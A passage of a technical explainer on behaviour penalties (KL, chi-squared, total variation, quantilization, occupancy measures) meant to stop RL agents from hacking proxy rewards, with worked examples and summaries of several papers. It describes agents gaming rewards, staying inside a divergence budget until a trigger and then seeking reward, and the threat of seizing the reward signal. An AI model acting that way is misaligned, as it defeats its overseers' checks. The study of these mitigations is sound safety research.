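As λ grows with α fixed, the policy concentrates on the demonstrator's most common action rather than imitating the whole mixture. At λ = 10, it chooses A 95% of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 60%. To copy the whole mixture, engineers have to raise λ and α together, which amounts to a KL penalty with a very large weight. If they instead lower α towards zero and keep λ fixed, they get the log-likelihood penalty, under which the policy jumps between A and D.

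Han and colleagues prove that raising λ never lowers the average log-likelihood of the agent's actions under the behaviour model. The average rises at a rate equal to the log-likelihood's variance divided by α, so it stops rising only when all the actions the agent still chooses are equally likely under that model. The probability of a single action can still rise or fall. C's probability rises from 2.8% to 10.9% as λ goes from 0 to 2, because the penalty reduces D's weight faster than C's, and then falls as A comes to dominate.

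In a test of whether the position on the spectrum matters in practice, ACPO, which adjusts λ during training, did better on all six datasets shown than agents trained with λ fixed at 0, α or 100. This supports adapting λ, but the fixed value of 100 was extreme. With α at 0.1 for the walking robots, setting λ to 100 raises the likelihood to the power of 1,000, so a weak result at that setting is little evidence about ordinary imitation. The comparison also measured reward, not how often the agents took rare actions.

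### Penalties below a threshold

With a threshold of 5%, only D is penalised, and the agent chooses among A, B and C by reward alone. It chooses C once the penalty on D exceeds 7, the difference between the rewards of C and D. A step penalty must therefore be higher than 7. A hinge on the log-likelihood gives D an unweighted penalty of ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, so its weight must exceed 4.35. A hinge on the likelihood itself gives D an unweighted penalty of only 0.04, so its weight must exceed 175.

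These penalties lead the agent to choose C, which no weight on the plain log-likelihood can do, but only while D's reward stays the same. If that reward rose to 20, a step of 8 would no longer deter the agent from choosing D.

The result depends on the threshold. A threshold above 1% and up to 9% works if the penalty is large enough. At 10%, C is penalised too, and a large step penalty makes the agent choose B. At 0.5%, none of the actions is penalised, so no penalty weight will stop the agent from choosing D.

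### Exponential and linear dependence on reward

KL and chi-squared divergence belong to a family called *f-divergences*, which have the form

D_f(π‖π_β) = Σ π_β(a) f(π(a) / π_β(a))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. When its slope f′ has an inverse, the best policy multiplies each likelihood by that inverse:

π*(a) = π_β(a) × (f′)⁻¹((r(a) − τ)/λ)

The number τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), a paper on training language models from human feedback, proves the formula for functions whose slope is undefined at zero, including KL. The slope for KL is a logarithm, and its inverse is an exponential, which gives the formula derived earlier.

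Chi-squared divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)², with slope 2(t − 1), so the inverse is a straight line. As *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) lists it, the multiplier is 1 + s/2, which gives

π*(a) = π_β(a) × (1 + (r(a) − τ)/(2λ))

Under the chi-squared penalty, τ is the demonstrator's average reward, 1.57, as long as no action's probability falls to zero. D's reward of 10 is 8.43 above that average, so at a weight of 2 its probability is 0.01 × (1 + 8.43/4), or 3.1%, compared with 40.2% under KL. If D's reward doubles to 20, its probability rises to 5.6% under chi-squared and 99.0% under KL.

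*EMA Policy Gradient* also shows how to reproduce one penalty with another by transforming the reward. A chi-squared penalty has the same optimal policy as a KL penalty with a logarithmically compressed reward. At a weight of 2, this compression shrinks D's lead over A from 9 points to 2.6.

The straight line can fall below zero, where it no longer gives a valid probability. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) extends the solution to such cases by setting those probabilities to zero. This removes actions with low rewards, not rare ones. In the example, A is the demonstrator's usual action, but it is removed first, once the weight falls below 0.285. At that weight, D has a probability of 15.8%.

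*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL divergence is too weak to stop a language model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. The argument rests on a *coverage coefficient*, the average of π(a)/π_β(a) over the learned policy's own actions. It is 1 for a copy of the demonstrator and grows as the policy relies on actions with few records, where the reward estimate is least reliable. The coefficient equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared penalty limits it directly. It is 16.6 for the KL policy at a weight of 2, and action D alone contributes 16.2 of that.

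Huang and colleagues prove that, with a chi-squared penalty, the amount of data needed to compete with a given policy depends on how well the records cover that policy. Without such caution, it generally depends on the worst-covered policy the agent could adopt. The guarantee applies only to statistical error. If D's reward is high because the designers forgot to reward something, more data about the same reward won't correct the omission.

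### Weights on different scales

A weight of 2 means something different for each divergence, so the figures of 3.1% and 40.2% don't show that chi-squared is thirteen times safer. The table gives the weights that lead to the same probability for D under each divergence.

| D's probability | KL weight | Chi-squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 4 | 0.63 |
| 40.2% | 2 | 0.10 |
| 97.5% | 1 | 0.036 |

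The ratio between the two columns goes from about 6 to 28, so no single conversion factor works across the whole table, but one does exist for very small changes to the policy. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) shows that all smooth f-divergences behave like chi-squared near the demonstrator's policy. With the definitions used here, the factor is 2, so a KL weight of 100 gives D 1.088% and a chi-squared weight of 50 gives it nearly the same, 1.084%.

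### Total variation favours only the best-paid action

Total variation behaves differently from both. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if engineers limit the total variation between the learned policy and the demonstrator's, only actions that are optimal for the agent's reward can become more probable.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the limit raises the probability of an action that isn't optimal. Moving a small part of that increase, ε, to an optimal action reduces the distance by ε at the first action and adds at most ε at the second. The new policy is therefore still within the limit but earns more reward, so the original policy wasn't the best. Cohen and colleagues prove this for whole sequences of actions by moving probability between sequences in the same way.

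In the example, D is the only optimal action. With a total variation limit of 0.1, the agent moves ten percentage points from A, which has the lowest reward, to D. The result is 50% A, 30% B, 9% C and 11% D. C never rises above 9%, whatever the limit, even when the demonstrator is entirely trustworthy and the behaviour model is perfect.

Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight λ makes the policy change in jumps as λ varies. Each unit of probability moved to D gains 9 in reward if it comes from A, 8 if from B and 7 if from C, and the penalty is λ in each case. When λ is above 9, the agent copies the demonstrator exactly. Between 8 and 9, it replaces A with D completely, so it chooses D 61% of the time. Between 7 and 8, it also replaces B, and below 7 it always chooses D.

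Comparing the three divergences is fairer when each is set to give D the same probability. The last column gives the average true reward, counting D as zero. The demonstrator's average is 1.47.

| Divergence | Setting | A | B | C | D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | limit 0.067 | 53.3% | 30.0% | 9.0% | 7.7% | 1.40 |
| KL | weight 4 | 48.8% | 31.4% | 12.1% | 7.7% | 1.48 |
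| Chi-squared | weight 0.63 | 32.7% | 40.3% | 19.3% | 7.7% | 1.71 |

Total variation leaves the designers worse off than if they had not trained the agent, and KL barely improves on the demonstrator. Under KL, the weight needed to offset D's large reward is so high that the modest differences between A, B and C hardly affect the policy. Chi-squared offsets it with a much smaller weight, so genuine improvements still affect the policy. These figures come from one invented example with a single extreme reward, but the explanation for them applies generally.

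Another reason Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation is that a finite KL divergence rules out anything the demonstrator never does. If D's likelihood were zero, a total variation limit of 0.1 would still let the agent choose D 10% of the time.

*Forward KL*, which averages over the demonstrator's actions instead of the agent's, lacks this protection. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimal policy is λπ_β(a)/(Λ − r(a)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forward KL can give probability to an action the demonstrator never takes if that action has the highest reward. In the example, D gets 77% at a weight of 2, compared with 40% under the usual KL penalty.

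### Rare but beneficial actions

Now suppose that D is a real improvement, such as an emergency shutdown that saves the turbine, and that its reward of 10 is correct. The results above stay the same because the formulas depend only on likelihood and proxy reward, so any penalty that keeps the agent from the hack also keeps it from the shutdown.

When D is the right action, each penalty restricts it differently. A hard threshold of 5% excludes D completely, and a step or hinge penalty does the same unless D's reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Under a log-likelihood penalty without entropy, the agent either always chooses D or never does. With KL at a weight of 4, the agent performs the shutdown in 7.7% of the cases that call for it, which may be the worst compromise for an emergency. Chi-squared contains D better than KL does, but this also makes D harder to choose when it is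 right. With the weights matched as in the last table, D would need a reward of about 30 under chi-squared to become as common as A, compared with 17.4 under KL.

Only the total variation penalty strongly favours a rare action, and only if that action is the best one. A rare action that is good but not the best gains no probability, so C stays at 9% when D is available. If D were absent, C would be the best action and could take probability from A.

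GX-Chen and colleagues point out that under a KL penalty, two actions with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the demonstrator's behaviour, whatever the penalty's weight. If two ways of stopping the turbine are equally good and the technician uses one fifteen times as often as the other, the agent will too.

A KL penalty also does little to stop an agent from abandoning a rare action. If the agent drops D and keeps the other three actions in the same proportions, its divergence from the demonstrator is only 0.01 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in training language models to reason. The usual KL penalty discourages a model from producing unlikely answers but not from losing valid ones, so the model can settle on a few shortcuts and incur little penalty. Raising the weight enough to prevent this penalized every departure, useful or not. The exact optimum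 never drops an action, so the danger comes from imperfect training or from a proxy reward that undervalues the rare action.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the reward but not the penalty. Their method, MARA, adjusts the reward of every answer above a quality threshold to offset the answer's rarity, so that all of these answers become equally probable at the optimum. With a reward threshold of 3 and a KL weight of 4, C and D would each get 11.6%. D would get 7.7% without the adjustment, so the change is an improvement if D is a shutdown but makes things worse if D is a hack. At a weight of 2, C and D would each get 15.4%, well below the 40.2% that D gets without the adjustment, because the probability MARA gives an answer does not depend on how far its reward exceeds the threshold.

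## What does a penalty on actions guarantee about outcomes?

People who run turbines or cars care whether the machine breaks down or hits someone, and a behaviour penalty affects those outcomes only indirectly. To find the strongest guarantee the penalty could provide, we first assume that the behaviour model matches the demonstrator exactly, although no real model does.

### A KL budget and a rare event

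A *KL budget* is an upper limit, K, on the total KL divergence between the agent and the demonstrator over a whole episode. Suppose a bad event has probability q when the demonstrator is in control and p when the agent is. Sort all possible episodes into those with the event and those without it. The total divergence then splits into three parts:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] + p D₁ + (1 − p) D₀

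D₁ is the divergence between the two policies among episodes with the event, and D₀ the divergence among the rest. Neither can be negative, so

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ K

The table gives the largest p that satisfies this when the event has a probability of one in a million under the demonstrator.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
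| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.82 | 100% |

These limits can't be improved without further assumptions, because an agent that controls whether the event happens can copy the demonstrator in every other respect and use the whole budget on the event. The bound is not much lower for rarer events, because it depends on the logarithm of q. With a budget of 1 nat, the agent can still raise an event's probability from one in a billion to 5.9%.

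A penalty indirectly limits how far the best policy diverges from the demonstrator, provided the possible gain in proxy reward is bounded. The agent could always copy the demonstrator and incur no penalty, so the best policy's penalty never exceeds its gain in proxy reward. If that gain is at most 50 per episode and the weight is 10, the divergence is at most 5 nats. A weight of 50 lowers this limit to 1 nat. If a reward hack can raise the proxy reward indefinitely, no weight guarantees a limit on the divergence.

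### Capping the probability ratio

KL divergence is an average, so an agent can offset one very large departure from the demonstrator's behaviour with many ordinary actions. A cap on the ratio between the agent's probability and the demonstrator's applies to every outcome separately. With a cap of 10, an event with a probability of one in a million can't become more likely than one in 100,000. A KL budget would have to be 0.000014 nats to guarantee the same limit, and that would permit almost no change of any kind. A cap of 10 also keeps the KL divergence below ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but a KL budget of 2.30 nats lets the event's probability reach 20%.

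*Quantilization* is a way to get such a cap. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the idea, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer ranks the demonstrator's actions by expected reward, keeps a top fraction of them, and picks from those at random in proportion to the demonstrator's own probabilities. If it keeps the top 10%, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was for the demonstrator.

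In the example with four actions, the top 10% consists of the reward hack D, which the demonstrator takes 1% of the time, and the best legitimate action C, which he takes 9% of the time. The quantilizer therefore chooses D 10% of the time and C 90%, and its average true reward is 2.70, compared with the demonstrator's 1.47. Raising D's proxy reward from 10 to a million would not change these results. Even when the quantilizer keeps the top 13%, which gives D the same 7.7% probability as in the comparison of divergences, its average true reward is 2.54, compared with 1.71 under the chi-squared penalty.

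However, the guarantee is only relative to the demonstrator. According to MIRI, the expected damage from a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% is at most ten times that from the demonstrator's distribution. If D did damage worth 100 instead of being worthless, the expected damage would be 1 for the demonstrator and 10 for the quantilizer, far more than the improvement is worth. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same cap on expected damage can get more reward than quantilization. She also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

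### Small departures over long episodes

The total KL divergence over an episode is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations the agent gets into. A divergence of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, enough to raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 76%. If an agent replaces a technician and raises the gain 20% of the time instead of 10%, it diverges by 0.044 nats per step, passing 1 nat after 23 steps and 10 nats after 226. To keep a 1,000-step episode within 1 nat, the agent could raise the gain only about 11.4% of the time.

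These are worst cases. An agent that departs slightly from the technician at every step uses up its budget on those departures and may never cause the bad event. But an agent that behaves normally for 990 steps and then does something disastrous can stay within the same budget.

Caps on probability ratios multiply across steps, whereas divergences add. Suppose the turbine shuts down if the gain goes up six times in a row, and the technician raises it 10% of the time, independently at each step. The technician then has a one in a million chance of raising it six times in six steps. If the proxy reward favours raising the gain, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% at every step will raise it every time, which makes the shutdown certain. Applying the same tenfold cap once, to whole sequences of six steps, would limit the probability of a shutdown to one in 100,000, but the agent would have to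 rank entire sequences instead of single actions.

A threshold penalty fails in the same way. Each raise has a likelihood of 10%, so with a threshold of 5% the agent can reach a one-in-a-million outcome without ever being penalised. The KL divergence at least reflects how unlikely the outcome is, since six raises made with certainty add up to 13.8 nats.

### Penalising unusual situations

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the same problem in a medical simulator. A controller gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and its proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. The trained policy's actions stay close to the original policy's, and the main difference is that it is more likely to give slightly less insulin. These small reductions add up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

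They propose penalising differences in the *occupancy measure*, which describes how often a policy visits each combination of state and action over time:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. A policy's average reward depends only on these frequencies. In the insulin example, the two policies take nearly the same actions, but their occupancy measures differ greatly because one policy keeps the patient in states that the other rarely reaches.

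Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The family includes every f-divergence, averaged over time and transformed by any increasing function. Once a penalty from this family is fixed, they can pick an environment where a policy improves the penalised objective while its true reward falls. This is compatible with the bound on rare events, because that bound limits how often an event happens but not how bad it is.

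### The guarantee for correlated proxies

A penalty on occupancy measures can give a guarantee if the proxy reward is reasonable. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a chosen base policy, which corresponds to the demonstrator. In traffic, average speed is correlated with short journeys as long as people drive normally. An agent that maximises average speed may have its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up the motorway but leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy.

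Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and T its gain in true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Then

T ≥ [G − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

as long as the policy never enters a combination of state and action that the base policy never visits. The proof subtracts r times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy. What remains is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy its average is zero and its variance is 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much that average can rise when the frequencies change by a given χ².

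Suppose r is 0.8, and the agent raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations with a χ² of 4. The penalty term is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, so the true reward rises by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the penalty term is 1.8 and the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

To use the bound, engineers maximise the proxy reward minus a weight times the square root of χ². The theoretical weight is the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²), so a more reliable proxy needs a smaller penalty. This protects against hacking but doesn't guarantee improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

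### What the experiments found

Occupancy measures are harder to compute than action probabilities, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the agent's occupancy measure and the base policy's. They train a discriminator network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio, and they use it to adjust the reward. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

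They compared penalties in simulations of traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy ignores political costs. The tomato proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. They also tested a language model, but there a whole reply counts as one action, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

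| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
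| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The insulin results fit the theory best. Penalties on actions stopped the reward hacking but gave no improvement over the base policy, whereas a chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. The same occupancy penalty closed just 11% of the gap in the pandemic task, and in traffic a penalty on actions worked nearly as well as it did. Penalties that compared only states were less reliable. In traffic, the states-only chi-squared penalty reached −2.18, barely better than the base policy.

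Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each penalty at the weight that gave the highest true reward. This makes the comparison between penalties fair, but designers couldn't choose the weight this way in practice because they can't measure the true reward.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but consider every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This leads to a tighter guarantee:

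T ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²)

An agent can't raise the proxy reward by G without a χ² of at least G². The formula therefore penalises only the divergence beyond what the proxy gain requires. In the example with r = 0.8, G = 1.5 and χ² = 4, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.375 to 0.406.

Both bounds apply to the four-action example because it amounts to a one-step episode. In this example, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.42, and the demonstrator's true reward is 1.47. The table shows what each bound guarantees for three of the policies.

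| Policy | Minimum by Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Minimum by Liu and colleagues' bound | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, weight 4 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| KL, weight 2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Chi-squared, weight 0.63 | 1.60 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

The tighter bound is almost exact for the KL policies because the two rewards differ only in D, the action whose probability rises most. For the chi-squared policy, the bound would be exact for any true reward with the same correlation of 0.42, because that policy changes the probabilities in proportion to the proxy reward, so all of its divergence goes towards raising the proxy reward.

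Liu and colleagues also found that an agent trained with ORPO still visited some states and actions that the base policy never visits, where the guarantee doesn't apply. They attribute this to too little training of the discriminator, and training it more reduced these visits considerably. They saw no such visits in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events, which is a serious gap for a safety method because those events matter most.

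In experiments, the new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is partly expected, because the method optimises worst-case returns. A more independent test used 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had higher average returns and less variation across a wide range of these levels.

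A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. Designers can then see from the weights of the worst-case reward which features the policy neglects. This variant performed worse when the true reward depended on features that were missing from training. Both versions need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues used grid search to choose values between 0.3 and 0.9. For a policy that raises the proxy, the guarantee holds only if the real correlation is at least as high as the chosen r.

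### Can any weight favour the intended policy?

An agent that never does worse than the demonstrator may still fall far short of what the designers want. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether an occupancy penalty could favour the intended behaviour at all. They used four small gridworlds:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5.
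- In Absent Supervisor, the agent should avoid a shortcut, but the observed reward penalises it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, diamonds earn 1 per step and rocks lose 1, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10.

For each gridworld they trained three policies. The *frozen* policy learned in a version without the hack and then stopped learning, the *hacking* policy learned from the observed reward, and the *oracle* learned from the true reward. They then scored each policy by its observed return J minus λ times its divergence D from the frozen policy, and checked whether any positive λ gave the oracle the highest score.

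The oracle beats the frozen policy if λ is less than (J_oracle − J_frozen)/D_oracle. If the hacking policy diverges further than the oracle, the oracle beats it when λ is greater than (J_hacking − J_oracle)/(D_hacking − D_oracle). Suppose the frozen policy, the oracle and the hacking policy have returns of 10, 14 and 30, and the oracle and the hacking policy have divergences of 2 and 6. For the oracle to beat both other policies, λ would have to be below 2 and above 4, which is impossible. If the hacking policy's divergence were 12, any λ between 1.6 and 2 would work. If the hacking policy diverged less than the oracle while earning more observed reward, no λ would work.

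The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. *Soft-Q* policies choose actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. *ε-greedy* policies choose a random action 5% of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value.

| Policy type | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
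|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft-Q | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable weight existed in 42 of the 160 cases, none of them in Rocks and Diamonds. How a policy randomises mattered more than the choice of divergence. The 42 successes are weaker than they look, because the weight could differ from run to run.

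The test compares only three policies, though, and training could find a fourth that improves on the frozen policy without hacking. That may be what happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato grid, where a chi-squared penalty on occupancy did better than training on the true reward. The two groups also used different base policies. So the test doesn't refute the guarantee against hacking, but it shows that a penalty weight large enough to stop a hack can also rule out the behaviour the designers wanted.

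Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative without the penalty. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without that experience. It rejects the experience if the behaviour without it scores higher under the agent's current estimate of reward. This method matched the oracle in all four gridworlds, but it needed initial data free of hacking, and in Tomato Watering it also needed a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

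### Emergency braking and habitual speeding

A behaviour penalty based on an exact model favours emergency braking when a child runs into the road, however rare such situations are, as long as the model takes the child into account. Drivers brake fully perhaps once in 10,000 moments overall, but the penalty depends on how likely braking is in that situation. If drivers brake 95% of the time when a child runs out, the negative log-likelihood is 0.05 nats for braking and 3.0 for driving on.

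The penalty discourages braking where drivers should brake but rarely do. If a pedestrian is half hidden between parked cars and only 2% of drivers brake early, an agent that always brakes early incurs a penalty of 3.9 nats each time. A threshold that penalises actions taken by fewer than 5% of drivers would also penalise early braking.

A limit that averages over situations, as SPOT's does, can also allow a dangerous exception. An agent that never brakes for a child has a divergence of 3.0 nats in that situation, but if the situation occurs in only one moment in 10,000, it adds just 0.0003 nats to the per-moment average.

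No choice of divergence can correct for behaviour that is harmful but common, such as habitual speeding or the technician's overheating of the turbine. Suppose 70% of drivers exceed the limit on a road. Always speeding has a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from their behaviour, and never speeding has one of 1.20, so the penalty favours speeding even without any reward for arriving early. If speeding raises the crash risk from one to two per million trips, the drivers average 1.7 and the speeding agent 2.0. The agent's crash rate is close to the drivers', as the ratio bound guarantees, but it is twice that of a car that never speeds.

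An occupancy penalty doesn't help either, because speeding is common on this road. The bound for correlated proxies may not apply, because the proxy and the true reward could be negatively correlated among these drivers if the proxy rewards early arrival and the true reward gives enough weight to crashes.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that KL penalties can produce a good policy when the reference policy already performs well enough. For cases where it doesn't, their method learns a correction to the proxy reward from people's preferences between the trained agent's episodes and the reference policy's. On the speeding road, someone could mark a speeding trip as worse than a lawful one, and the correction would lower the speeding trip's reward even though most drivers speed.

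## What if the behaviour model misjudges the demonstrator?

Even if the behaviour model is close to the demonstrator, an agent that stays close enough to the model to incur only a tiny penalty can still do things the demonstrator never would. Ordinary distances obey the *triangle inequality*: if the plant is 3 km from the station and the station is 2 km from the town, the plant is at most 5 km from the town. KL divergence doesn't obey this rule, so adding the agent's divergence from the model to the model's divergence from the demonstrator doesn't limit how far the agent can be from the demonstrator.

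Cohen and colleagues prove this with a choice between two outcomes. Suppose a technician never switches off the turbine's cooling, but the behaviour model gives switching it off a probability of 0.5%. The technician's divergence from the model is −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats, so the model fits well. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the technician, because the agent sometimes switches off the cooling and he never does. The divergence would still be infinite if the model's error were a million times smaller.

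The agent can also exceed 0.5%. With a budget of 1 nat, measured from the model, it can switch off the cooling 30% of the time, and with 5.3 nats it can do so every time.

Maximum likelihood averages over the demonstrator's actions, so giving probability to an action he never takes worsens the fit only by leaving less for the actions he does take, which lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.005 nats here. The behaviour penalty instead averages over the agent's actions, and the agent can take the misjudged action as often as its budget allows.

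More records of the demonstrator's behaviour reduce the model's error, but the penalty for exploiting that error grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian estimate, gives an event that has never happened in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2). An agent that makes the event certain therefore incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats after 1,000 trials and 13.8 nats after a million.

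### A theorem about new situations

That calculation assumes the technician has faced the same situation many times. Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for situations with no precedent. Their behaviour model is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so short programs count for more. The predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability it assigned to the observed data, and averages the programs' predictions by weight. When the data are trusted people's actions, the predictor is a *Bayesian imitator* of those people.

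The argument combines four claims:

- In an unprecedented situation, the imitator has no evidence about what the demonstrator would do, so it has to leave some probability on actions that the demonstrator would in fact never take.
- A reinforcement learning agent can seek out one of those actions and make it common.
- Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them: search for the actions that lead to the most reward, and take them.
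- Because the imitator favours short programs, it is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

The proof starts from any program that the imitator considers. A second program can behave identically until some event E first happens, and seek reward from then on. If describing the second program takes Δ more bits, its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so data can't change the ratio of their weights before then. Since every program has such a counterpart, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight predicts reward-seeking once E occurs. An agent that seeks reward from that moment on therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ ln 2 nats over the rest of its life. If Δ were 20 bits, the fraction would be about one in a million and the divergence at most 13.9 nats. The theorem as printed divides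 by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a valid bound about twice as large.

The extra length is the sum of four parts:

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the rule for scoring outcomes, which is very short if it just adds up rewards, and E is the triggering event. The product vξ is the value v that the policy has to exceed, multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. This number determines when the search stops. Since v can be any value below the maximum, it can often be chosen to make the product simple, though this may make the policy slightly worse. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

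Cohen and colleagues call d small but don't estimate it. If the whole addition took 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, the bound would be 1,109 nats, which is far too large to matter for an agent with a total limit of 20 nats. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per step accumulates that much in about 111,000 steps. It can imitate the model until E occurs, using almost none of its allowance, and then use everything it has accumulated. So the theorem is much more worrying for long-running agents with a per-step allowance than for short episodes with a fixed total.

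The theorem shows only that there is a nearly optimal policy that incurs only a small penalty. Training might not find it, and the policy might be harmless. To link high reward to harm, Cohen and colleagues also assume that getting nearly maximal reward is itself dangerous, for example because the only way to secure it permanently is to take control of the reward signal. They call this fairly plausible for a sufficiently clever agent acting in the real world. On the turbine, it would mean that disabling the fatigue sensor earns more reward than any way of running the machine without tampering.

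### Why more data helps so slowly

The number of recorded actions doesn't appear in the bound. More data can affect the bound only by raising K(E), as simple events occur and are no longer new. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. The recent one takes only slightly longer to describe.

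The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof relies on the fact that step number T happens for the first time at step T, and some enormous numbers are very easy to describe. Ten to the power of a hundred takes a few characters to write, while most numbers of that size take about a hundred digits. So however long the records are, there is always a later time step that is easy to describe, and reaching it is an unprecedented event.

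It may be very far off, though, and operators who replace their agent every month would never reach it. The practical argument is based on more ordinary surprises. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still keep encountering road conditions that have never occurred before.

Some of these results may not apply to a real model, since nobody can compute Solomonoff induction exactly. The figure of 2^(−Δ) and the extreme slowness of the improvement both depend on the model holding a reward-seeking twin of every hypothesis it considers, which no neural network does. The failure of the triangle inequality and the agent's ability to amplify a small mistake don't depend on those twins. It is less clear whether neural networks share the preference for simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever,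 who argues that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but they treat this as a question for experiment.

### The silent teacher

In the experiment, the agent and Mixtral, a language model close to the state of the art at the time, continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral's predictions for the teacher's lines also served as the behaviour model. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

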